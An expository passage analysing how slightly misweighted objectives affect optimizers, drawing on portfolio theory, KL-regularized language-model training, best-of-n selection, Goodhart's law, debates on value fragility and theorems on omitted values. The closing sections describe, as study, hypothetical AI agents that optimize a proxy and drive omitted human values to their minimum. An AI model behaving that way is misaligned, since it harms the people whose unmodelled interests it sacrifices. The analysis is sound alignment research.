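A small absolute change in a weight can be a large proportional change. Suppose an agent gives A a weight of 0.99 and B a weight of 0.01, and must choose between two options. The first scores 100 on A and 0 on B, and the second scores 0 on A and 20,000 on B. The weighted totals are 99 and 200, so the agent chooses the second option.

If B's weight falls to 0.001 and A's rises to 0.999, the totals are 99.9 for A and 20 for B, and the agent switches to A. Each weight has moved by 0.009, less than half as far as in the 100-hour example. Yet by the old weights the total falls from 200 to 99, because B's weight has shrunk by nine tenths. The percentage guarantee here is only about 10 percent. The opposite change loses a larger share of the total. If B's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the agent switches to B, and the total by the old weights falls from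 99.9 to 20.

Whether a change in a weight looks small also depends on the units. If the designer counts B in thousands, the second option scores 20 on B, and B's weight falls from 10 to 1 instead of from 0.01 to 0.001, which few people would call a slight adjustment. The proportional change is a better measure because it is the same in any units. Developers who give a small weight to something that seldom matters, such as preventing a rare kind of accident, have the most reason to check the proportional change. If such a weight falls to zero, the value drops out of the objective, and Neth discusses separate theorems for that case.

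### Losses that the weighted sum does not show

Both limits apply to the loss in the old weighted sum, but the people affected may need some of both values and so judge outcomes differently. In the earlier example of three plans, the compromise scores 60 on each value, and the agent switches to all-A if A's weight rises from 0.59 to 0.61. By the old weights, the switch lowers the score from 60 to 59. But if A is food and B is clean water, and an outcome is only as good for people as the scarcer of the two, the same switch lowers the outcome's value to them from 60 to zero.

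The reply to Carlsmith doesn't help here, because the agent's objective is far from the true one. All-A has a weighted sum of 59 under the old weights but is worth nothing to the people affected, so e would have to be at least 59. However, the reweighting doesn't always cause the loss. In the original 100-hour example, the agent puts everything into one project both before and after the swap, so people who need both projects get nothing either way. No choice of weights reliably helps them, because the even split can at best tie with other allocations.

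Neth describes a university department that maximises its number of publications. Perhaps more papers can make up for a slight loss of significance, but no number of papers can make up for significance falling to its minimum. This proxy omits significance altogether, but a weighted sum that includes it has a related problem. As long as publications have a positive weight and the department can keep producing more of them, enough papers will outweigh any loss of significance.

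Neth also compares the features of an outcome to parties bargaining over fixed resources. A good settlement would not leave all the parties that the proxy ignores with nothing. John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, which Neth cites, selects the settlement with the highest *product* of the parties' gains. If the two value scores are the gains, the product is 60 × 60 = 3,600 for the compromise and zero for all-A, whereas their weighted sums differ by only one point.

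A party can also lose everything when nobody needs a mixture. In the earlier example where each project supplies medicine to a different town, the first town loses all 100 units even if the reweighting is smaller. If its weight falls from 0.5001 to 0.4999, the total under the old weights falls by only 0.02 points, from 50.01 to 49.99. An even smaller reweighting that still switches the choice can bring this drop arbitrarily close to zero, but the town's loss stays the same. A limit on the loss in the total therefore places no useful limit on what any one party may lose. With 1,000 towns of equal weight and equal supplies, cutting one off entirely reduces the total by 0.1 percent.

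The value scores may also leave out the harm done by switching. If the weights fluctuate around the switching point, medicine may go to one town this month and to the other the next. Each reversal barely changes the weighted sum, but neither town can plan for it, and every new route costs money.

### Large changes in investment portfolios

Financial economists have long studied how small errors in an objective affect the best choice. A *mean-variance* investor divides money among assets to get a high expected return with little risk. In one common formulation, the investor maximises expected return minus a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the returns spread. The portfolio's expected return is a weighted sum: each asset's share of the money times that asset's expected return, or *mean*. An error in one mean therefore acts much like a change in one value weight. (Finance writers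 usually call the shares of money "weights", but "holdings" avoids confusion here.)

In *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, Best and Grauer (1991) computed portfolios with non-negative holdings and found that a small increase in one asset's mean return drove half the securities out of the portfolio but hardly changed the portfolio's expected return or standard deviation. When the only restriction was that the holdings add up to the budget, their analysis showed that the portfolio's expected return and variance could also be extremely sensitive to changes in the means.

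The limit on the loss helps explain this contrast. Changing the portfolio because of a wrong mean produces a gain when measured with that mean and a loss when measured with the true one. The penalty for variance is the same in both measurements, so it cancels when the gain and the loss are added. The loss is then at most the error in the mean times the change in that asset's holding. If no holding can be negative, an asset's share of the budget can change by at most 100 percentage points, so overstating its mean by 0.1 percentage points costs the investor at most 0.1 points of return after the penalty for risk. If the investor can also sell borrowed assets to buy others, a holding may change by many times the budget, and this cap no longer applies. The limit covers only return minus the risk penalty. Return and risk could still both change in ways that offset each other, so the limit alone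 does not explain why both were stable in Best and Grauer's computations.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems* shows that the best portfolio is a piecewise linear function of changes in the means, so holdings like these move along connected straight lines and, strictly speaking, don't jump. The penalty for variance has the same effect as diminishing returns in the 100-hour example. But when two assets are close substitutes, swapping one for the other barely changes the penalty, so a slight change in a mean can shift a great deal of money.

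*Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (Ovalle, Laird and colleagues, 2026) examines when this sensitivity does serious harm. It studies investors who ignore expected returns and minimise variance with non-negative holdings. The inputs are estimates of risk, so the comparison with value weights is looser. In the paper's two-asset example, the volatilities (standard deviations of return) are 0.99 and 1, and the returns have a correlation of 0.99, so they move almost in step. The best portfolio holds only the first asset. If that asset's volatility were 1, the best portfolio would hold half of each, and at about 1.01 it would hold only the second. Ovalle and colleagues describe changes at such thresholds as discontinuous, but under their formula for this example, the split changes continuously as the first asset's volatility rises.

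A complete reversal adds little risk here. Putting all the money in the second asset gives the highest variance of any permitted split, which is 1, compared with 0.98 for the best portfolio. The investor's variance can never be more than about 2 percent above the minimum. But frequent trading can be expensive. Ovalle and colleagues simulated an investor who estimated risks from the previous 63 trading days and adjusted the holdings daily for 250 days. Purchases and sales together averaged 14.23 percent of the portfolio per day. If each trade cost 0.1 percent of the amount traded, the total cost over the 250 days would be about 3.6 percent of the portfolio's value.

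This kind of instability can also occur when assets are not nearly identical. Ovalle and colleagues also simulated three assets with volatilities of 1, 1.8 and 2, and a correlation of 0.48. The third asset was just slightly too risky to include, so estimation errors kept moving it in and out of the portfolio. Average turnover was lower, at 2.17 percent. With real returns from seven companies, including Visa, Shell and Pepsi, turnover was 6.23 percent, and four of the seven repeatedly entered and left the portfolio.

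Making the portfolio less sensitive can do more harm than the sensitivity did. In another of their examples, four assets have a volatility of 1, four have a volatility of 2, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. A rule that ignores the correlations always holds all eight assets, so its holdings are very stable. But the best portfolio contains only the four less volatile assets, and the rule's portfolio has a variance about 42 percent higher.

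Practitioners disagree about how serious the problem is. *Error Maximization*, a chapter in a guide to asset allocation, acknowledges that small errors can substantially distort the holdings when assets have similar returns and risks, but concludes that in most cases optimization is "reasonably robust to estimation error". In *Comment on Kritzman*, Michaud (2019) disputes a similar argument Kritzman made in 2006. Michaud used Kritzman's example of eight countries' stock indices with nearly identical returns to simulate investors who had to estimate the inputs from 60 months of data. The table shows their annualized utility, a score that rises with return and falls with risk, at three levels of risk aversion.

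| How the investor chooses | Risk aversion 0.5 | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes with the correct inputs | 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Divides the money equally | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Optimizes with estimated inputs | 3.4 | 1.3 | −2.0 |

Dividing the money equally loses between 0.1 and 0.8 points, while optimizing with estimated inputs loses between 1.2 and 2.9. Michaud heads an investment firm and recommends an optimization method named after him as a remedy, so he has an interest in the result. But the comparison shows that choosing among similar assets doesn't guarantee a small loss.

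This result is consistent with the limits on the loss because the errors in the inputs are large. If an asset's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percent, an estimate of its mean from 60 months is typically off by about 0.65 percentage points a month, or nearly 8 points a year. In the simulations, the estimates for all eight countries are wrong at once. *Estimation Risk in Portfolio Selection* finds that estimation error is more severe when there are few observations relative to the number of assets, and for investors with a high tolerance for risk, who penalise variance lightly and so come closer to maximising a plain weighted sum. In Michaud's table, by contrast, the loss is largest for the most risk-averse investors, perhaps because their utility falls further for each unit of unnecessary risk.

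## Two ways optimization gets stronger, and what each does to sensitivity

The limits on the loss assume an agent that always picks the option with the highest total, which real systems don't do as reliably. According to premise 4 of the amplification argument, stronger optimization makes the change larger or sharper. Optimization can get stronger through more reliable selection or better options. More reliable selection makes the agent more sensitive to its weights near a switching point but less sensitive elsewhere. Better options can raise or lower sensitivity, depending on whether the extremes or the compromises improve more.

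### The Boltzmann rule

The main example of an optimizer in the paper by Cross and colleagues follows the *Boltzmann rule*. It picks option x with

probability = p(x) × exp(k × S(x)) / Z,

where S(x) is the option's weighted sum and k is the selection strength. The *prior* p(x) is the option's probability without any optimization, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. If two options have the same prior and one scores a point more, the agent is e^k times as likely to pick it, where e is about 2.718. Cross and colleagues illustrate the rule with four outcomes. At k = 1 the two best outcomes have both gained probability, but by k = 10 only the best one is still gaining.

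Physicists call this rule the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a softmax or Boltzmann policy (Dymetman 2026, *Exponential families from a single KL identity*). The rule also describes an agent that tries to pick the option with the highest total but misjudges each total by a random error, if the priors are equal and the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Smaller errors correspond to a larger k, so a system that judges its options more accurately has a higher selection strength.

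*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule with several weighted objectives. Only the product k × S(x) matters, so the value of k depends on the units of the scores. The values below are for the scale of the 100-hour example, where the pure options score 100.

Suppose that all-A and all-B are the only options and have equal priors. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, their totals are 51 and 49, so the odds in favour of all-A are exp(2k) to 1. After the weights swap, the odds are the same in favour of all-B. The probability of all-A therefore falls by

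(exp(2k) − 1) / (exp(2k) + 1) = tanh(k).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(k), is close to k when k is small and levels off at 1 when k is large. The table shows how much the probability of all-A falls when its weight drops by 0.02 from three starting points.

| Selection strength k | A's weight falls from 0.51 to 0.49 | From 0.61 to 0.59 | From 0.80 to 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
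| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.76 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A very weak optimizer responds about equally to all three reweightings, while a strong one reverses its choice if the weights cross 0.5 and otherwise hardly responds.

### Why the response rises and then falls

A general formula explains this pattern for any number of options and values. Raising the weight of value j slightly increases k × S(x) at a rate of k times x's score on j. The logarithm of Z increases at a rate of k times the *expected* score on j, which is the average over all options at their current probabilities. (Dymetman gives the underlying result, that the gradient of log Z is the vector of expected scores.) So each option's probability grows or shrinks, in proportion to its size, at the rate

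k × (its score on j − the expected score on j).

Options that are better than average on j gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying each option's change by its score on value i and adding up gives

rate of change of the expected score on i = k × Cov(score on i, score on j).

The *covariance*, Cov, is positive if options that score above average on i also tend to score above average on j, and negative if they tend to score below average on j. When i = j, it is the variance, which is never negative, so raising a value's weight never lowers the expected score on that value. The formula is also symmetric, so a small change in B's weight has the same effect on the expected score on A as an equal change in A's weight has on the expected score on B.

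With equal weights in the two-option example, each score has a variance of 2,500, and their covariance is −2,500. Moving 0.02 of weight from A to B changes A's expected score by

k × (2,500 × (−0.02) + (−2,500) × 0.02) = −100k.

At k = 0.01 this correctly predicts a fall of 1 hour. At k = 5 it predicts a fall of 500 hours, although the agent has only 100 to move. The formula gives the slope at one setting of the weights, but for a strong optimizer the slope is very steep at the switching point and flattens almost immediately.

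It flattens because the covariance depends on k too. An agent that picks all-A 99.9 percent of the time has almost no variance in its choices, so even a large k times that variance is small. At a weight of 0.60, halfway between 0.59 and 0.61, all-A leads by 20 points, and the agent is most sensitive at a k of about 0.08. In general, for two options with equal priors and a fixed lead, sensitivity peaks when the agent picks the leading option about 82 percent of the time. Beyond that, stronger selection makes the agent less sensitive to its weights.

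*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a similar formula for changes in k itself, in which raising k changes an expected score at a rate equal to its covariance with the total. The paper adds that reducing k slows the movement of probability. That is true if the better options start out rare, because the covariance then grows at first as k rises. With two equally likely options, reducing k speeds up the movement, because the covariance is largest at k = 0, when the agent is undecided.

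Stronger selection increases the total response only up to a point. As A's weight goes from 0 to 1, the probability of all-A rises by tanh(50k), which is 0.46 at k = 0.01 and above 0.999 at k = 0.1. Increasing k beyond 0.1 only makes the same rise happen over a narrower range of weights. The probability climbs from 10 to 90 percent over a range about 0.022/k wide, which is 0.22 at k = 0.1 and 0.0044 at k = 5.

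### Selection strength in language-model training

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for departing from a *reference model*, usually the same model before this stage of training. They measure the departure by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of the model's outputs. The training objective is

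expected reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the size of the penalty. Dymetman derives the unique best solution, which is the Boltzmann rule with the reference model as the prior and k = 1/β. Halving the penalty therefore doubles the selection strength.

Typical penalties make k very large. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a commonly used β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely outputs more than 10^43 times as probable. Suppose one of two such answers scores 1 on thoroughness and 0 on brevity, and the other scores the reverse. With weights of 0.51 on thoroughness and 0.49 on brevity, their rewards differ by only 0.02. At this β, the fully optimized model is still about 485 million times as likely to give the first answer as the second, and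 swapping the weights reverses those odds.

These odds describe the best solution to the training problem, but training may stop well short of it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyse an idealized process with two possible outputs, in which each training step adds the same amount to the log odds between them. After t steps of size η, the process has in effect applied the Boltzmann rule with k = η × t, so longer training acts like a larger k. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also finds that the log probability ratio changes linearly over time under idealized learning. It attributes models' tendency to settle on a few outcomes to the objective itself, not only to too little exploration or too weak a penalty.

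The same logic may apply to broader behaviour as well as single answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a Gibbs distribution over a model's problem-solving strategies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares imperfect policies when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. It finds that, for a small enough β, any fixed advantage in expected reward outweighs closeness to the original model. It makes the qualitative prediction that training will then tend towards policies that concentrate on very few outputs.

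Lu and Jiang also tested a version of the covariance formula on real models. One small training step changes the expected score on an objective by approximately the step size times that score's covariance with the weighted sum of all the scores. This covariance is a weighted sum of the covariances between objectives. Giving more weight to an easy objective can therefore make the score on a harder one fall instead of rise, if the two scores are negatively correlated in the model's current answers.

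Lu and Jiang trained several open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on two or three rewards at once. In one instruction-following experiment, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the weighted sum on about 42 percent of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value on a scale from 0 to 1, while compliance with constraints rose by 0.19. But in a summarization experiment, the share of source content covered by the summaries fell from 0.241 to 0.054, even though the covariance was negative on only about 2 percent of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the formula describing a single step, which may not predict the result of many steps.

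One of their methods raises an objective's weight during training whenever its covariance falls below a target. On a set of maths problems, with the highest target, the weight on accuracy grew to 74 percent of the total. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. This large reweighting had a moderate effect, so the very large odds at the theoretical optimum don't reliably predict how a particular training run will respond.

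Selection strength in this sense is also partly a design decision, because a developer can train a very capable model with a heavy penalty or a much less capable one with almost none.

### Choosing the best of several samples

Another way to optimize a language model's answers is *best-of-n*, in which the system draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n means stronger selection, but it works differently from a larger k because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, not how far apart their rewards are.

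If the reference model produces all-A and all-B equally often, best-of-2 chooses all-A 75 percent of the time when A has the larger weight and 25 percent when B does. Best-of-10 chooses it about 99.9 and 0.1 percent of the time. Changing A's weight from 0.5001 to 0.4999 has the same effect as changing it from 0.51 to 0.49. Under the Boltzmann rule with k = 1, the tiny reweighting lowers the probability of all-A by only 1 percentage point. So with only two possible answers, the choice probabilities of even a weak best-of-n optimizer jump at the switching point. If the model can produce many answers with a range of scores, a small reweighting changes the winner in only some of the draws, so the average response can be gradual.

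No single k corresponds to a given n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that, for a fixed n, best-of-n doesn't generally approximate the Boltzmann distribution. The paper studies a variant that draws n samples and chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher rewards. The variant's KL divergence from the Boltzmann distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

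A common measure of best-of-n's strength is its KL divergence from the reference model, for which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of

log(n) − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives about 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in samples adds only a little over 2. The true divergence can be much lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values in examples where the divergence levels off. With two equally likely options, the divergence cannot exceed log(2), or about 0.69, because an optimizer can do no more than always pick the better one.

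The two kinds of selection may differ less in average performance than they do at a tie. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with Boltzmann weighting over 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Under both methods, the improvement in a more trusted "gold" reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the comparison budget.

### When the options themselves improve

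Suppose an agent always picks the option with the highest total. Its options start at (100, 0) for all-A, (0, 100) for all-B and (60, 60) for the compromise. It then becomes able to achieve 300 on either value alone. How this affects its sensitivity depends on how much the compromise improves. The table shows how far the agent's choice moves, in units of value score, when A's weight falls by 0.02.

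| Options | From 0.51 to 0.49 | From 0.61 to 0.59 | From 0.91 to 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: pure options at 100, compromise (60, 60) | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Everything triples: 300 and (180, 180) | 0 | 216 | 0 |
| The extremes pull ahead: 300 and (90, 90) | 424 | 0 | 0 |
| The compromise catches up: 300 and (270, 270) | 0 | 0 | 272 |

If everything triples, the agent switches at the same weights as before, but each jump is three times as large. If the compromise improves only to (90, 90), the agent never chooses it, because one of the pure options always scores at least 150. Instead, the agent switches directly between the extremes when A's weight crosses 0.5. If the compromise reaches (270, 270), it is the best option whenever A's weight is between 0.1 and 0.9, so for most weights the more capable agent is less sensitive than the weaker one.

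The range of weights for which the compromise is best depends on the ratio c/m, where c is the compromise's score on each value and m is the score of the pure options. The compromise is best when A's weight is between 1 − c/m and c/m, as long as c is more than half of m. The ratio is 0.6 at the start and stays there when all scores triple. It falls to 0.3 when the pure options improve more than the compromise, and rises to 0.9 when the compromise improves more than they do.

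In the example of medicine for two towns, a larger lorry might triple the amount delivered under every plan. Fast roads from the depot to each town would mainly improve the extreme plans, which serve only one town, if driving between the towns still took most of a day. A road between the towns would mainly improve the compromise, which serves both. Greater capability doesn't by itself favour any of these cases, so premise 4 needs a reason to expect that an agent's new abilities will help it serve one value at a time more than several at once.

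A good compromise can also increase the loss from the errors that remain. Suppose people weight A and B equally. Before the growth, the compromise is worth 60 points to them and each pure option 50. After the compromise has caught up, it is worth 270 and each pure option 150. The theorem of Cross and colleagues on tradeoff proxies implies that some such proxy still leads a strong optimizer to the worst point on the frontier. A weighted sum does so only if it puts a weight above 0.9 on one value, which is a much larger error than was needed before. But the agent then forgoes 120 points, or 44 percent of the best total, compared with 10 points, or 17 percent, before the growth.

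Growth can also act like stronger selection, because an agent that keeps the same k becomes more decisive as its options improve. Under the Boltzmann rule, tripling every score has the same effect on the probabilities as tripling k. If the only options are all-A and all-B and k is 0.1, the swap from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the probability of all-A by 0.10 when they score 100, and by 0.29 when they score 300.

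### How often a small shift matters

A strong optimizer changes its choice only when a shift in the weights crosses a switching point, so the number of switching points matters as well as the size of the jump at each one. Suppose m switching points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and A's weight is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A shift of d then crosses a switching point with a probability of about m × d, as long as this is below 1. But on a frontier of fixed length, more switching points mean smaller jumps, each about 1/m of the whole length.

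The two effects cancel, so the average response stays the same, as it did when only the shape of the frontier varied. On a frontier 141 units long with ten switching points, a shift of 0.02 causes a move of about 14 units one time in five. With one switching point, it causes a move of 141 units one time in fifty. A more capable agent may have a more finely divided frontier, which makes changes more frequent but smaller. If its frontier is also three times as long, the average change triples. In all three cases of growth, A's score in the best option climbs from 0 to 300 as A's weight goes from 0 to 1, so the average response triples, even in the case where the agent is insensitive to most reweightings.

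Having more values can also make an agent's choice more sensitive to small shifts in weight. Suppose an agent can fully serve any one of its values but has no useful compromises, so it always serves the one with the largest weight. Moving 0.02 of weight from that value to the runner-up changes the choice if the lead is less than 0.04. If all possible sets of weights are equally likely, this happens in 4 percent of cases with two values and about 31 percent with ten. (For n values, the probability is 1 − 0.96^(n−1).) The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the average weight is 0.5 with two values and 0.1 with ten, so the same shift is proportionally five times as large with ten.

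### Weights tuned until the system looks balanced

These estimates treat the weights as random, but designers choose them deliberately. A designer might adjust the weights until an early, weak version of a system gives A and B about equal attention, then keep those weights for a stronger version. This risks putting the weights right next to a switching point.

In the simplest case, the worry is justified. Suppose all-A and all-B are the only options and have equal priors. The agent then picks them equally often only when both weights are 0.50, which is the switching point. If the designer accepts anything between 45 and 55 percent, any weight on A from about 0.40 to 0.60 passes at k = 0.01. If the final weight is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a later drop of 0.02 crosses the switching point 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a weight drawn uniformly from 0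 to 1. At k = 0.1, the acceptable range is only 0.49 to 0.51 and the same drop crosses the switching point half the time, so testing on a somewhat stronger system makes the problem worse. At k = 5, the designer would have to set the weight to within 0.0002 of the switching point to keep the split between 45 and 55 percent.

When the priors are unequal, stronger optimization alone can make a balanced system almost completely one-sided. Suppose the system would pick all-A 80 percent of the time without any optimization. At k = 0.1, the designer has to lower A's weight to about 0.43 to get an even split, which makes all-B score about 14 points higher than all-A. If k then rises to 1 with the weights unchanged, the probability of all-A falls from one half to about 1 in 260,000. A further weight shift of 0.02 wouldn't come close to the switching point, so the new behaviour is stable under small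 reweightings, but it isn't the balance the designer wanted.

GX-Chen and colleagues show a similar reversal in a simulation. Their reference policy produces an output with a reward of 0.75 about seven times as often as one with a reward of 1.0. They calculate that the preference should flip when the penalty β falls below about 0.132. In the simulation it flips between 0.15 and 0.10, with the rewards unchanged.

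A good enough compromise removes the problem. With the plan that scores (60, 60), equal weights give equal average scores on A and B at every selection strength, and they lie midway between the switching points at 0.4 and 0.6. With the plan that scores (45, 45), equal weights also give equal averages, but they are the point at which a strong optimizer switches from one extreme to the other. The table shows how often the agent picks the compromise in each case, with equal priors for all three options.

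| Selection strength k | Compromise scores (60, 60) | Compromise scores (45, 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36 percent | 32 percent |
| 0.1 | 58 percent | 23 percent |
| 1 | almost 100 percent | 0.3 percent |

At k = 0.01 the two systems look much the same. A designer who checks only whether A and B do equally well on average would see no warning at any strength, so the individual choices are more informative. If the agent picks the compromise more often as k rises, the balance is probably robust, but if its choices shift towards an even mixture of extremes, that suggests a switching point is nearby.

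Even a robust balance can disappear if the options improve unevenly. Suppose the pure options rise to 300 and the compromise only to (90, 90). Weights of 0.50 and 0.50, which used to be in the middle of the compromise's range, are now exactly where the agent switches between all-A and all-B. The designer hasn't changed the weights, and tests on the earlier system would have shown that shifting them by up to almost 0.1 did not change its preferred plan.

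## Goodhart's law: misweighted values compared with missing ones

A designer who tunes the weights on a weak system treats its balanced behaviour as evidence that the weights are right. That evidence can become unreliable once a stronger system optimizes for the same weights. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People who worry about slightly wrong values often appeal to this law, but many of their examples and theorems concern values that the objective leaves out. A value with slightly too little weight usually fares much better than a value with none, except where the agent can trade values against each other at a nearly constant rate.

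### When a proxy and its goal come apart

In the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, a proxy tracks the real goal over ordinary options but not at the extremes. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith sketches the argument for an agent with a slightly wrong utility function. This function correlates with the true one over a limited range of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the correlation breaks down. A very high score on the wrong function then gives no information about the true one, so the agent's pick is no better, on average, than a random option. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

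In the 100-hour example, the reweighting changes the weights from 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B to 0.49 on A and 0.51 on B. If every point in the triangular feasible set is equally likely, the old and new totals have a correlation of about 0.998. This correlation breaks down completely on the frontier, where no hours are idle. There it is exactly −1, because every hour moved from A to B lowers the old total and raises the new one.

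The conclusion still doesn't follow. By the old weights, a random point in the triangle scores 33 on average, while an agent that maximises the new total chooses all-B, which scores 49 out of an attainable 51. Both totals rise with both value scores, so an agent that maximises either total leaves no hours idle, and the perfect negative correlation covers a range of only 2 points.

### Is value fragile?

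In 2009 Yudkowsky claimed that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Carlsmith recounts his examples. Without boredom, people might spend eternity replaying a single optimized experience. If contact with reality doesn't count, they might end up in experience machines, which simulate a pleasant life. If consciousness doesn't count, the future might be full of flourishing that nobody experiences. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one such change would destroy all value on its own, but not that every such change would.

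The researcher Katja Grace objected that these are rather specific kinds of "slightly different". All of them omit something entirely, so they give little reason to think that a future would be worthless if its designers gave variety 2 percent less weight than it deserved.

Yudkowsky has also claimed more broadly that the value of the outcome "falls off rapidly" as one mutates an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. But a mutation could alter a weight, a definition or a sign, with very different results. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of the whole specification, which it describes as essentially a one-bit change that produces the worst possible outcome. The change in the weights is enormous, however, because every weight ends up as far below zero as it was above.

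According to the same note, small changes usually have small effects, for instance when the values resemble a convex loss function. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this, because a weighted sum is convex and its best option can still jump. The note predicts that under strong optimization, a non-trivial fraction of realistic approximations to human values would be catastrophic and a non-trivial fraction would turn out well.

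How worrying these claims are depends partly on what counts as a slight difference. Carlsmith points out that paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned AI's goal, are much more than slightly different from human values. An AI with slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty would be a fairer test. Even mild optimization for paperclips leads to different behaviour from mild optimization for human values, because a world that is fairly good for people contains few paperclips. When two sets of values are similar, mild optimization for either leads to much the same behaviour, and it takes more extreme optimization to produce a clear difference. He leaves open how much more extreme the optimization must be. When the values differ only in their weights, that depends on the distance to the nearest switching point.

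Some values don't have this problem. An agent that only wants at least one paperclip to exist gains nothing from a second. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering has little to fear from a world of paperclips or rocks, because neither contains suffering. Carlsmith also suggests that an agent may be "nice", meaning that it gives some weight to how well things go by another agent's standards. He thinks this works especially well if the agent's own values are fairly easy to satisfy with resources.

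A simple example supports that qualification. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between its own project, which it weights at 0.9, and ours, which it weights at 0.1. If it maximises a plain weighted sum on the straight frontier, it gives us no hours. If each project has logarithmic returns, it gives us 10. A small weight on our project is therefore worth a lot if the agent's returns diminish, but may be worth nothing otherwise.

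### How narrow is the target?

The extremal argument doesn't specify how similar two sets of values must be before it stops applying, so it may also apply between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures without boredom or contact with reality, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, written mainly by Grace and published in 2024, develops this into a separate argument for existential risk. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would regard the other's future as a radical loss. The page's counterargument is that people might largely agree after enough reflection.

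AI Impacts also quotes an example of Grace's in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people are probably still at odds if their projects compete for energy. Projects A and B likewise conflict only because they need the same hours.

Whether good futures are a narrow target also depends on how their features combine. Suppose a future has ten important features, each at 90 percent of its best level. The future has 90 percent of the maximum value if value is the average of the features, but only about 35 percent if value is their product. If one feature falls to zero and the other nine are perfect, the average is still 90 percent but the product is zero. Yudkowsky's examples make sense if human value behaves more like a product.

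When the true value of a plan is a product, an agent with slightly wrong weights can still do almost as well as possible, but one that also combines the values in the wrong way can lose everything. Suppose there are 100 hours to divide between A and B, and the true value is the hours on A times the hours on B. The best plan is 50 hours on each, for a value of 2,500. An agent that also multiplies but is slightly biased towards A, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 as exponents, spends 51 hours on A and 49 on B, which lowers the value to 2,499. An agent that has the same weights but adds the weighted hours spends all 100 on A, which lowers the value to zero.

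### What happens to an omitted value

The case against omissions is on firmer mathematical ground. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who can't list everything that people care about. Their model works as follows:

1. The state of the world has several attributes. Human utility rises with every one of them, and each has a minimum level.
2. The attributes compete for resources. A cost function that also rises with every attribute must stay within a fixed limit.
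3. The designer gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
4. From a given starting state, the robot changes the world continuously, always within the limit, until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value or grows without end.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

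Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the minimum may be harmless. But their second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a bounded set that includes its own edges. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on the robot's algorithm or on which attributes the designer leaves out.

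The boundedness condition excludes the one-for-one trade-off between A and B if both scores can fall without limit. The agent could then move a million units from B to A without changing a total that counts them equally. The feasible states worth at least 50 would have no bound in either direction, so the theorem doesn't guarantee harm in this case.

If both projects have logarithmic returns, the condition holds. An agent that ignores B keeps cutting B's hours, and each tenfold cut lowers true value by about 2.3 points, no matter how many cuts came before. The gain on A soon becomes negligible because A can never have more than 100 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this in terms of *sensitivity*, the extra utility from an attribute per unit of resource spent on it. Their sufficient condition is that each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends towards zero as the attribute grows,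 along with some technical requirements on how utility and cost add up.

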